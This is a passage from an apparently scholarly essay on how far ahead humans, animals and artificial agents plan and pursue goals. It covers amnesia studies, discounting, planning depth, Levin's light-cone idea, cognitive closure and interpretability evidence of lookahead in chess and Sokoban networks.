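Some patients with amnesia can still imagine scenes well. P01, one of the five patients in the 2007 experiment, was severely amnesic but imagined scenes as well as the healthy participants matched with him. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, studied another such patient, Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, but scans showed activity in the remaining tissue. That tissue may be enough for imagining scenes, or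 Jon may have learned to build them from general knowledge.

Researchers have even disagreed about whether the same patient can imagine her future. Donna Kwan and colleagues reported in 2010 that H.C., who also has developmental amnesia, had trouble doing so, while *Patient HC* reports that she can. Larry Squire and colleagues also found that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events. Differences in how much tissue survived, when the damage occurred and how the researchers scored the descriptions could all contribute to the conflicting results. With so few patients, it is hard to separate these explanations.

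### Valuing a future that one cannot picture

If people need to imagine a future event before they can care about it, K.C. should have had no reason to wait for anything. Psychologists measure how much people care about delayed rewards by offering a series of choices, such as 60 dollars now or 100 dollars in six months, and changing the amounts until the person has no preference. They often fit the answers with a hyperbola,

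V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k is how steeply she discounts. If k is 0.01 per day, 100 dollars in 100 days is worth 50 dollars now.

*Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that the amnesic patient K.C. discounted future rewards systematically and at a rate within the range of healthy people, even though he could not imagine what he would do with the money. Later studies of other amnesic patients also found normal discount rates. A person can therefore value a delayed reward normally without imagining receiving it.

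K.C. could instead have used general knowledge to think about the future, which Suddendorf and Corballis call semantic prospection. He knew what money was for and that six months is longer than a week. His case is difficult to explain if future goals require mental time travel, but not if they require only that an agent can think about other times, as Hoerl and McCormack hold.

According to WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'* (2014), the philosopher Carl Craver, with Kwan, Chloe Steindam and Shayna Rosenbaum, argued that amnesic patients such as K.C. have trouble remembering and imagining events, but that it is a stretch to conclude they have no awareness of time. A person can know that she was born before she went to school, and that she will be older next year, without recalling her first day in class or imagining her next birthday.

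Other patients give this argument some support. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients with hippocampal damage how events might have turned out differently, using tasks that did not require reliving anything. The patients did about as well as healthy people, and could change the order of events to reach a plausible alternative. This would be difficult for someone who could only update their picture of the present. In a thesis by Halilova (2019), H.C. reported that her personality had changed more in the past five years than it would in the next five, as healthy participants also did about themselves. She apparently had a view of herself over ten years that did not depend on revisiting particular events.

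But knowledge and imagination may not be fully separate. Verfaellie, Race and Keane argue that damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, may also impair thinking about the future in general terms, because this too can involve retrieving and combining details. Some papers still treat severe amnesia as an altered awareness of time, including *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*. Part of the disagreement is over whether awareness of time means knowing about the future or feeling that one will live through it.

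### Conflicting results on patience

Research on dementia seems to conflict with this. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment discount more steeply when they are worse at remembering events and imagining future ones. But Alzheimer's disease affects much more than these abilities. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, also tend to choose smaller immediate rewards, so damage there could explain some of the impatience. The amnesic patients are better evidence about the hippocampus because several of them had damage largely confined to it.

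Imagining the future affects people's choices, even if they can choose without it. Healthy people are usually more willing to wait for a reward if they first imagine a specific event around the time it would arrive. One group of researchers found no such effect in amnesic patients. But *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, by Kwan, Craver and colleagues, tested whether the effect requires detailed imagining and found it in most of their amnesic patients. A cue such as "your sister's visit in May" might work by bringing to mind what the person knows about May, without her picturing the visit.

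Recalling past events increases patience less reliably than imagining future ones. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of recall in three experiments, reported in *A fragile effect*. In the first, recall increased patience on one measure of discounting but not on another, and the later experiments showed no consistent effect. If memory and foresight were parts of one ability, we might expect exercising either to increase patience. The results suggest that thinking about the future is what increases it, wherever the material for those thoughts comes from.

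### How many moves ahead people look

A person who can imagine her retirement may be unable to plan a dozen moves ahead in a board game. Researchers usually have to infer a person's planning depth by fitting a model to her choices.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a planning task with six boxes. From each box, the volunteers could move to either of two others by pressing one of two keys, and each move won or lost a known amount. They had two to eight moves to earn as much as they could. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, so considering them all would take a long time.

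A model that searched every sequence to the end gave the higher value to the option people chose 77 per cent of the time. People did better than chance even on some long sequences, so they were looking ahead. But they often stopped early. Huys and colleagues modelled this by giving the search some probability p of ending after each move, with everything beyond that point counting as zero. The average value of a sequence is then

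r₁ + (1−p)r₂ + (1−p)²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the amounts won or lost on each move. This is the discounted return with a discount factor of 1−p. If p is 0.2, the effective horizon is five moves. A person who stops searching early can therefore look exactly like a person who searches to the end but cares less about later rewards.

The volunteers were especially likely to stop looking ahead after imagining a large loss. Suppose a sequence of moves loses 70 and then wins 140, for a profit of 70. If someone stops at the loss 60 per cent of the time, their average estimate of the sequence's value is −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, so doing nothing looks better. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the model estimated a higher chance of stopping after a large loss than after other moves. The volunteers also disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this dislike alone did not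 explain their choices.

Pruning can save effort without reducing earnings if an equally good route avoids the loss. One group always had such a route, but the other groups kept pruning even though it cost them money. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex rather than a considered way to save effort. Their best model, which also assumed that people were drawn to boxes that had often led to rewards, correctly predicted 91 per cent of choices.

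People leave out losses when they plan, and *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that they also ignore unlikely branches. In the same study, older adults planned less deeply than young ones.

Skilled players seem to look further ahead. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game like noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. It is simple to learn but has about 12 million billion possible positions before the game ends. In their model, a player gives each position a rough score based on patterns such as three pieces in a row, then explores the most promising continuation, updates the scores and repeats. The player also prunes poor moves, makes mistakes and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Planning depth is the length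 of the best line of play the player has found when the search stops.

The model fitted players best with a planning depth of four to six moves, counting both sides' moves. Among thirty people who played over five sessions, depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63 per cent against their earlier selves. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on their phones.

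The researchers tracked players' eyes to check that the model was measuring real search, and found that players tended to look at the squares the model explored. In another test, players given 20 seconds per move planned about 0.6 of a move deeper than those given five, but played no better, possibly because they overlooked more patterns.

The exact figure of four to six is less certain than the effect of practice. Players reported looking less far ahead than that. The model plans later moves only loosely, and sometimes keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop sooner, the estimated depth fell but still increased with expertise.

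Estimates from chess also vary. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, cite studies in which top players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. Their own experiment suggests that a person's planning depth varies partly because people adapt it to the problem. Participants traced a path on a phone screen to collect all the gems in a grid without visiting any point twice. They could solve some problems by always going to the nearest gem, but others required them to consider up to eight gems together to avoid a dead end. The 65 people in the analysis tended to begin with a plan only as deep as each problem required. They still succeeded less often as the required depth rose, so their ability to adapt was limited.

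Memory helps with this kind of planning, but not by letting people recall events from further back. *Searching for answers* (2023), a comment on the four-in-a-row experiments, places them in an old debate over whether experts mostly recognise patterns or search more deeply. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising patterns helps experts search more deeply. Experts were better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game, and someone who can assess a position quickly has time to assess more of them. A player may know these patterns without remembering any of the games in which she learned them.

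### How a short search can serve a long goal

Five or six moves in a game take a minute or two, but people spend decades trying to raise children, pay off mortgages and master the violin. They can do this partly by splitting a long task into subgoals, as in the trip from Leeds to Naples. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* gives examples ranging from cooking dinner to completing a PhD.

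People also use memory to avoid searching the same part of a plan twice. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, found that people develop favourite sequences of actions for reaching particular subgoals and reuse them as units. Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, compare this to a Londoner who works near Tottenham Court Road and is planning a trip to the cinema. She already knows how to get to Tottenham Court Road, so she needs to plan only the rest of the journey.

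Habits can stand in for the part of the future that a person does not search. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe people as planning a few steps and then using a learned value for whatever comes next. For a search of two steps, the value of a plan is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V,

where V is how well things have usually gone from the situation that the plan reaches. A student does not have to imagine every benefit of passing an exam, because she has learned that passing exams is good. But learned values can mislead. In the six-box experiment, one box often led to a large reward. On about 40 per cent of trials in which they had only one move left, people paid 20 to enter that box instead of collecting 20 elsewhere, although there was no time to reach the reward.

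Subgoals and habits do not explain why someone keeps the same distant goal from one year to the next. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. Someone who intends to go to Naples in June treats the decision as settled and works out how to get there. She rules out conflicting plans and reconsiders only if something relevant changes. This is useful to anyone with limited time to think, because they only have to search for the next step.

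A person pursuing a distant goal has to remember her commitment to it, or have something to remind her. K.C.'s choices about money required no such memory, because both options were in front of him when he chose. He would probably have found it much harder to train for a new job over several years, even if he valued the salary, because he would have kept forgetting what he had decided and how far he had got. A diary or a relative might have helped. Normal discounting is evidence that a person can value a distant outcome, but not that she can pursue one without help.

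### Training as a surgeon

Suppose a 16-year-old in England decides to become a surgeon. She has two years of school left, then five at medical school, two as a junior doctor and about eight in surgical training, so she will be at least 33 when she finishes.

She takes chemistry because medical schools ask for it, so the distant goal directly affects her first choice. *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making* describes how people use information about later stages in early decisions like this, then concentrate on one subgoal after another. Once she is at medical school, she doesn't need to think about becoming a surgeon on most days.

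On a Tuesday in her second year, friends invite her to the pub. She has an anatomy exam on Friday.

| What guides her | How she uses it | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the exam rules and most of the anatomy | Remembered as facts | Learned over the past two years |
| She once tried to revise after a party and fell asleep | Remembered as an event | Last term |
| If she goes out, she will be tired tomorrow, have only Thursday to revise and may fail | Searched | Three or four steps, ending on Friday |
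| She usually goes to the library after lectures | Followed as a habit | No search |
| Her phone shows the date of the exam | Used as a reminder | Friday |
| She has to pass the second year | Held fixed as a subgoal | A few months |
| She is going to be a surgeon | Held fixed as a commitment | About 14 years |

She compares going out on Friday with staying in, but she doesn't compare surgery with accountancy. Her goal of becoming a surgeon, 14 years away, is why Friday matters, but it isn't part of the search. If she had K.C.'s amnesia, she would lose her memory of the party and of much that had happened since she chose medicine, but she could still understand why a surgeon has to pass exams.

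She holds the goal fixed, but it differs from the squirrel's instinct because she can reconsider it. If she developed a permanent hand tremor, she would probably give up surgery, even though Tuesday's invitation and Friday's exam would be unchanged. She might then compare becoming a psychiatrist with leaving medicine, and that search could have only two or three steps, each lasting several years. The rule proposed earlier for measuring a dog's horizon, which is to change only the distant outcome and see whether behaviour changes, would give her a horizon of many years, even if she spent most evenings thinking no further than Friday.

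### One person, several horizons

Her planning depth on Tuesday is three or four steps, the search covers three days, and her goal distance is 14 years. K.C. could judge the value of a reward months away but could hardly describe tomorrow. None of these figures can be calculated from any of the others.

A patient who fails one test and passes another may only have found the first one harder, and describing an imagined beach is more demanding than choosing between two sums of money. The evidence that the tests measure separate abilities is stronger if other people show the opposite pattern. K.C. was willing to wait for a future he could not picture. The volunteers who would not wait two minutes for four times as much video game time showed the reverse, since they could presumably imagine two minutes later.

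Even the discount rate does not give humans a single time horizon. An exponential and a hyperbolic discounter could both value a reward 100 days away at half its full amount. For a reward 14 years away, the exponential weight is 0.5⁵¹, or less than a trillionth, while the hyperbolic weight with k = 0.01 is about 2 per cent. Over an endless future, the hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, so hyperbolic discounting has no equivalent of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Either curve could fit the results of a laboratory test with delays of a few months fairly well, so the test might not show whether a student gives any weight to a career many years away.

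Pezzulo and Levin can accommodate all this because they let the dimensions of a light cone vary independently. But a diagram of the student would need separate marks for what she remembers, what she searches and what she is committed to. If it marked only her search, it would not distinguish her from a classmate who has no plans beyond Friday.

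## Whether some goals are permanently beyond an agent

The student who wants to be a surgeon can hold a goal 14 years away because she can think about the year she expects to reach it. Levin believes many agents could never do this. He writes that his light-cone diagram shows a class of goals "forever inaccessible to a given agent". One of his examples is a rat, which has some memory and can plan ahead a little, but cannot effectively care about what will happen in the next town in two months.

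Someone who has never thought about the price of copper could start caring about it tomorrow, say by taking a job at a copper mine. If Levin is right, nothing like that could happen to the rat.

### An argument for inaccessible goals

Levin draws the boundary without arguing for it step by step. The argument below is a reconstruction that starts from what he says about goals:

1. To pursue a goal, an agent needs an internal state that differs depending on whether it has reached the goal.
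2. An agent with a fixed architecture has a limited number of internal states.
3. So some possible futures differ in ways that make no difference to any of its internal states.
4. So the agent cannot have the goal of bringing about one of those futures rather than another.

The premise about needing an internal state is close to Levin's view. He says pursuing a goal takes separate mechanisms for measuring the present state, storing the set point and reducing the difference between them. He also says the boundary depends on which goals an agent's cognitive apparatus can handle. But he does not count internal states, or argue that an agent with a limited number of them can't tell some futures apart. That argument is part of the reconstruction.

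*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that pursuing goals takes internal structure. It assumes only that an agent does nearly as well as the best possible agent on goals up to a certain depth (roughly, the number of stages in the goal), and argues that such an agent must contain a model of its world. This applies to agents with many goals, so a thermostat, which has only one goal, could still work without one.

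The premise should require only that something inside the agent differs according to which future it is aiming at. A stricter reading, in which something inside the agent must differ depending on whether the goal is reached, rules out too much. A person who plants an acorn will die before the tree is full-grown, so nothing inside her will ever depend on whether it got there. She can still aim at a tall tree rather than a bare field, because she can represent both now. A thermostat also meets the weaker requirement, because its dial is in a different position for 18 °C and for 20 °C.

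With that change, the argument only requires counting. Suppose the future consists of ten yes-or-no facts. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible futures, and a goal is the set of futures that count as success. An agent that could hold any such goal would need 1,024 bits of memory, one for each future. With 20 facts it would need about a million bits, and with 60 facts about 144,000 one-terabyte drives.

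Therefore no finite agent, including a person, can hold every possible goal. This doesn't show which goals an agent can't hold, but nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of combinations that nobody would want, such as either rain on Monday with an even number of buses, or sun on Monday with an odd number of buses and a late post. The argument also doesn't involve time, since the ten facts could all be about this afternoon.

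### What an agent can represent, predict, affect and care about

The argument concerns limits on what an agent can represent. An agent may also be unable to predict a future, affect it or care about it. It can face any of these limits without the others.

| Agent and future event | Represents it | Can predict it | Can affect it | Cares about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A squirrel that forgets an acorn, and the oak that stands there in 100 years | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
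| An astronomer, and the solar eclipse of September 2090 | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A gambler, and tomorrow's spin of the roulette wheel | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| You, and whether a pebble in your street moves an inch tomorrow | Yes | Roughly | Yes | No |
| The person planting an acorn, and the tree in 100 years | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes |

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) distinguish an agent's *care cone*, the states it cares about, from its *physical cone*, the states it could physically reach from its present one. An agent can care about states too distant for it ever to interact with, as when someone hopes there is life in a galaxy billions of light years away. The physical cone can also include states that don't matter to the agent, such as a pebble lying an inch further to the left.

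Levin's 2019 definition of the light cone covered only events that an agent can measure, so it would exclude a tree that reaches full size after its planter's death. By 2022, both in his own work and with Doctor and colleagues, Levin described the light cone's boundary as the scale of an agent's possible goals, regardless of how far the agent can sense or act, which means the tree is included.

Doctor and colleagues write that humans, perhaps uniquely, can have goals that extend past a human lifespan. They add that some Buddhist goals appear impossible to achieve, such as a bodhisattva's vow to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient life. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) allows for such goals by defining the pursuit of a goal as acting to achieve it, whether or not the agent can succeed. Its example is a political organisation that works for a just society, even if no society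 will ever be fully just.

A goal can therefore be unachievable without being inaccessible in Levin's sense. For about two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. The people who had tried were still pursuing a goal, and they could say exactly what would count as success.

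### How much memory it takes to wait

An agent needs very little memory to keep track of long periods, which suggests that distance alone does not make a goal inaccessible.

Suppose an agent has n possible internal states, its next state depends only on its present state and its input, and the input never changes. After n steps it has occupied a state n + 1 times, counting the start, so it must have been in at least one state twice. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, so the agent is now in a loop. If it has not performed some act by then, it never will. It therefore can't time a single act for more than n steps ahead.

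With ten bits of memory, the agent has 1,024 states. If each step takes a second, it can wait about 17 minutes. With 32 bits it can wait about 136 years. With 59 bits, fewer than the 64 that the word "February" takes in ordinary computer text, it can wait 18 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

An agent can wait even longer if its input changes. If it counts sunrises instead of seconds, ten bits of memory are enough to count almost three years. An agent that changes state at random needs only two states to wait a long time, though its timing will be poor. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of acting each second, it will wait 11.6 days on average but has about an 8 per cent chance of acting on the first day.

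Even a bacterium has enough parts to be a clock of this kind. If 32 sites on its receptors could each be either tagged with a methyl group or untagged, they would have as many combinations as a 32-bit counter, although in a real cell the tags do not count anything.

An agent's goals are limited less by how long it can wait than by what it can represent. The time lock on a bank vault can wait until Monday morning, although nothing in it represents banks, money or Monday. To have the goal of drawing a pension, an agent needs to represent what a pension is, what would count as getting one and which of its present actions make a difference. A closer date does not make this easier, so a dog would find a pension that starts on Tuesday as hard to understand as one that starts in 30 years.

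Distant goals are harder to pursue well, because predictions tend to get worse further ahead and the number of possible plans grows. But an agent can still have a goal that it pursues badly.

### What a system cannot find out about itself

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves a limit that applies to every finite physical system. It considers a system that exchanges information with its environment across a boundary. To get anything meaningful from this information, the system needs a standard of comparison, called a *reference frame*, much as someone measuring a table needs a tape measure.

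They prove that a system can't use a reference frame to find out how large that frame is, or what it would do with every possible input. Any frame complex enough to be interesting takes more bits to build than it can read, so it can't read enough to count its own parts. The system also can't use the frame to learn these facts about its other reference frames or another system's.

There will therefore always be inputs that a system can receive but could not have predicted. Adding more layers to its model of the world, including layers that monitor the other layers, can't make the model complete. Fields and colleagues compare this with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

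The proof doesn't depend on how far in the future an input arrives. An input a thousand years away could be more predictable than one arriving in the next second. The theorem applies to both bacteria and people, so it can't explain why people have longer horizons.

The theorem is more relevant to how anyone could discover an agent's horizon. Fields and colleagues infer that a system's light cone can be determined better from its environment than from within the system, which would mean that people can't find the limits of their own goals by introspection. But outside observers have a similar problem. For systems without quantum effects, the theorem follows from Moore's older theorem that no finite series of limited-precision measurements can determine everything a black box would do. A box that has beeped at every press for a month might contain a counter that silences it after the ten-millionth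 press. Similarly, experimenters could find good evidence that a dog has a long horizon but never strictly prove that it has a short one.

### Cognitive closure

Philosophers have debated a similar claim about what minds can understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey presumably can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn sees no reason to assume that humans can grasp everything.

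McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, because it can't see atoms. But it might still notice that ice melts and wonder why, without ever being able to understand the answer.

McGinn thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Through introspection we are aware of our experiences, but not of how they depend on the brain. We also can't form a concept of an experience unlike any we have, such as what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes. A full theory of how brains produce consciousness would apparently have to give us that concept, so he doubts we could understand the theory.

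If he is right, closure need not depend on distance. Whatever links your brain to your consciousness is in your head now, about as close in space and time as anything could be. Closure to an answer is also different from closure to a goal. Philosophers have had the goal of explaining consciousness for centuries, even if they were all bound to fail.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, say that a claim of cognitive closure has to show that the obstacle is in the mind rather than in the world, that it holds in principle, and that it is complete. Even a cleverer observer in our place could not see past the edge of the visible universe or predict the result of a truly random process, so neither limit is cognitive closure. By this standard, Levin would have to show more than that a rat knows nothing about the next town, because the rat may never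 have been there.

Their main objection is that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. His arguments are about how baffling consciousness seems, so they show at most that the true theory would never make intuitive sense to us, a limit Vlerick and Boudry call psychological closure. We might still be able to state the theory correctly, just as a student can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners even though nobody can picture one.

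Similarly, hardly anyone can feel the difference between 100 million years and 200 million, but geologists reason about both. A poor feeling for distant times may make people care less about them, but it does not prevent people from having goals that far ahead. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn's view against a direct argument by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel.

### Notebooks and locked refrigerators

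The argument for inaccessible goals assumes that an agent has a limited number of internal states, but an agent can get around this limit by storing information outside itself. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine with a small number of internal states that reads and writes symbols on a tape, which can be as long as the task requires. Such a machine can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. It can also wait for any length of time, because what it reads on the tape keeps changing.

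An agent can pursue a goal beyond its current horizon by changing its surroundings in advance. A gardener who would forget by Friday can write "prune the pear tree" in her diary for next February. In Levin's example, someone who wants to be healthier locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys. At midnight she cares more about being full than about her health, but she is too lazy to look for the keys, so the lock still helps her reach the longer-term goal.

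But a notebook is useful only to an agent that can read it. A dog can't use a calendar to keep track of its next vaccination, even if the date is written there. External memory therefore helps most when an agent already understands the goal and lacks only storage. For AI agents that keep notes, there is also the question of whether they lack only storage or understanding as well.

### Guide dogs and pension funds

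A guide dog may help its owner complete a three-year degree, but the degree is the owner's goal, not the dog's. Pezzulo and Levin make a similar point about cells. Cells in an amphibian may work together to build a limb, a goal that seems incomprehensible to the cells themselves. A cell that leaves the collective, as in cancer, stops working toward that goal. Joining a collective therefore creates a larger agent that has the goal, but the goal remains inaccessible to the cell or dog.

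People are different because they can understand the goals of the groups they belong to. A pension fund may owe payments in 60 years, after all its present staff have retired. Its contracts, accounts and hiring rules keep the goal in place, and any clerk can find out what the payments are for. Institutions also let people affect more than they could alone. Pezzulo and Levin contrast a bacterium that tracks the sugar around it with a person who works to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. One economist could conceive of that goal, but achieving it would take governments and many other people.

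An institution's time horizon, like a thermostat's, is distinct from its age. A town council that has repaired the same sea wall every spring for 300 years may never have planned beyond the next winter. If it starts saving in 2026 to replace the wall in 2090, it has a goal 64 years away.

### Naming what one cannot model

McGinn uses the letter P for the property of the brain that explains consciousness, and argues that nobody can grasp what P is. If he can name it, he can also want somebody to discover it. People can therefore have goals about things they can't model.

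Suppose a woman inherits a sealed envelope that she may open in 2040, and decides to follow the instructions inside. She doesn't know what they are, but her goal is definite because they determine what would count as success. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes distinguishing the form of a goal representation from its meaning. Her goal is simple in form, but it could require anything from selling a house to learning Welsh.

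In the same way, someone can want the people of the year 2500 to have whatever they value most, even if nobody alive today could understand what that will be. But naming a goal without knowing what it is gives little guidance on how to pursue it. Before she opens the envelope, the woman can do little more than keep it safe and avoid commitments for 2040.

Naming a goal also does not fully avoid the counting argument. A page of 3,000 characters holds at most about 24,000 bits in ordinary computer text, while an arbitrary goal about 20 yes-or-no facts can take a million bits to specify. A memory card in the envelope could hold such a goal, but only because somebody else had stored the details.

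This reply applies much less well to dogs. A dog may fetch its lead when it hears "walk", but understanding "whatever the envelope says" requires much more.

### Growth and redesign

A two-year-old can't plan for her tenth birthday, but a few years later she can, so that goal wasn't permanently beyond her. Levin says the scope of an agent's goals can shift during its lifetime, so a single genome corresponds to a range of light cones. In his 2019 paper, he adds that a lineage can also shrink its light cone, and that bioengineering or AI will probably produce agents with much larger light cones than ours. "Forever inaccessible" must therefore mean inaccessible to the agent as it is now.

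Whether a goal is permanently beyond an agent depends on how much the agent can change and still be the same agent. If any change makes it a new agent, then every goal it lacks is permanently beyond it, and the claim that some goals are permanently beyond an agent becomes trivial. For example, someone who had never thought about the price of copper could never pursue a goal involving it, because thinking about it would make them a different agent.

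If an agent can survive any amount of redesign, the argument no longer shows that any particular goal is permanently beyond it. However large the agent becomes, there will be some goal that it can't hold, but it may be able to hold that same goal if it grows larger still. Likewise, the theorem about unpredictable inputs doesn't show that any particular input is permanently unpredictable. A larger model will still be incomplete, but it may predict an input that the smaller one missed.

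A more useful standard is what an agent could learn with the brain or body it has. By this standard, a goal is permanently beyond an agent if no upbringing or training could give it that goal. A Cro-Magnon woman could not have wanted to repair a satellite, because her culture had none. But her brain was probably much like ours, and if she had grown up today she might have become an engineer. Pezzulo and Levin describe how one invention makes others possible, as when cooks turn flour into dough, dough into bread and bread into crumbs for other dishes. People can gain new goals in this way without any change in their brains.

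### The limits of a bacterium, a dog and a human

If goals require representation, a bacterium can't have a goal for next month. Training is unlikely to help, because nothing in its navigation pathway represents a later event. Engineers might give it a genetic timer that switched on a gene after a month, but that would be like a time lock on a vault, which opens on schedule without representing the future. If goals are defined by function instead, bacteria could have distant goals even without engineering.

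The claim is much less secure for dogs. Levin's limit of two weeks is untested, and so is the suggestion by Doctor and colleagues that a dog probably can't care about something two months from now and 100 miles away. In the same year, Levin used a figure of two months for the rat.

Keeping track of time takes little memory, which is a reason to doubt any figure for how far ahead an animal can pursue goals. If Hoerl and McCormack are right, a dog can't think about any time other than the present, so it can't think about tomorrow any more than next month. If they are wrong and a dog can represent tomorrow, counting up to 30 days takes only about five bits, so a lack of memory for the date can't be what stops it from thinking a month ahead.

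A dog may find it hard to learn about outcomes that come long after their causes, but that difficulty should increase gradually with the delay, not appear suddenly at two weeks. People have trained dogs for thousands of years without any well-known case of a dog preparing for next month. This is some evidence of a limit, although few trainers have had a reason to try teaching a dog to do so.

A person can name almost any future she would have a reason to want. The exceptions are goals too long to write down and perhaps goals that need concepts no human can form. Nobody could describe such a concept in detail, though McGinn may have named one.

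People more often run into the limits on prediction, influence and care. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the Sun's eventual death, some of whom work toward long-distance space travel. Astronomers can roughly predict it about five billion years ahead, but nobody can prevent it today. A 30-year-old can picture her own old age far more easily and do far more about it, yet she may still not save for it.

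## How far ahead artificial agents plan and carry out tasks

Researchers can look for plans more directly in an artificial network than in a dog's brain, because they can read every number in the network and change any of them in the middle of a decision. They can also give it the same task a hundred times, with no memory carried over between attempts. But these systems change so quickly that a result from two years ago may describe models that hardly anyone still uses.

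Most of the evidence is about language models, networks that produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next action. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this program the *harness*. Others call it a scaffold.

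Chen and colleagues complain that researchers use "long-context", "long-horizon" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably. They say a model has a long context if it can read many tokens at once, and a task has a long horizon if it takes many steps. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available much later. An agent with a short context can complete a long task if its harness keeps summarising the work so far. Even a model with a very long context may retain no information between sessions.

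The *context window* is the amount of text a model can read at once, and it sets a memory depth in tokens rather than hours. A model that reads and writes 2,000 tokens a minute fills a 200,000-token window in 100 minutes. If it exchanged one 50-token message a day, the same window would last about 11 years. The usable depth is often smaller than advertised. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites tests in which models' effective context lengths were well below their official limits.

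Agents also have memory outside the context window. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory inside the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training), from external stores such as text notes and searchable databases. An agent without an external store is a little like the amnesic patient K.C., because its weights hold plenty of facts about the French Revolution but no record of what it did yesterday.

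### Lookahead in a chess network

The most detailed evidence of how far ahead a neural network plans internally comes from chess. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. It might do this by recognising moves that usually work, without representing what follows them.

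To find out, they collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position in which the network's top move was different. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the altered position, a method called *activation patching*. Replacing the activity for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50 per cent to 13. Among unrelated squares, the largest effect was, on average, equivalent to a drop from 50 per cent to about 37.

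They also trained a *probe*, a small program for reading one piece of information from a network's activity. It was 92 per cent accurate at identifying the player's next move, which is the third in the sequence if each side's turn is counted separately.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the search to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe could still find the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and that move seems to be near the network's limit. The network also represented alternative lines of play, and disrupting one often led it to choose the other. The importance of the later moves varied greatly with the pattern of captures. This look-ahead range is similar to the four to six moves that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people playing four in a row, though the games and methods differ too much to draw firm conclusions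 from the similarity.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so they showed that the network can look ahead but not how often it does. Lookahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the same network "forgets" and argues that learned preferences override lookahead in those puzzles. An observer who saw only the wrong move might conclude that the network had not looked ahead.

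### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without any built-in model of the game or method of search. Its network still formed plans, which probes could read from its activity. When the researchers altered a plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans form in a way that resembles searching forwards and backwards at once.

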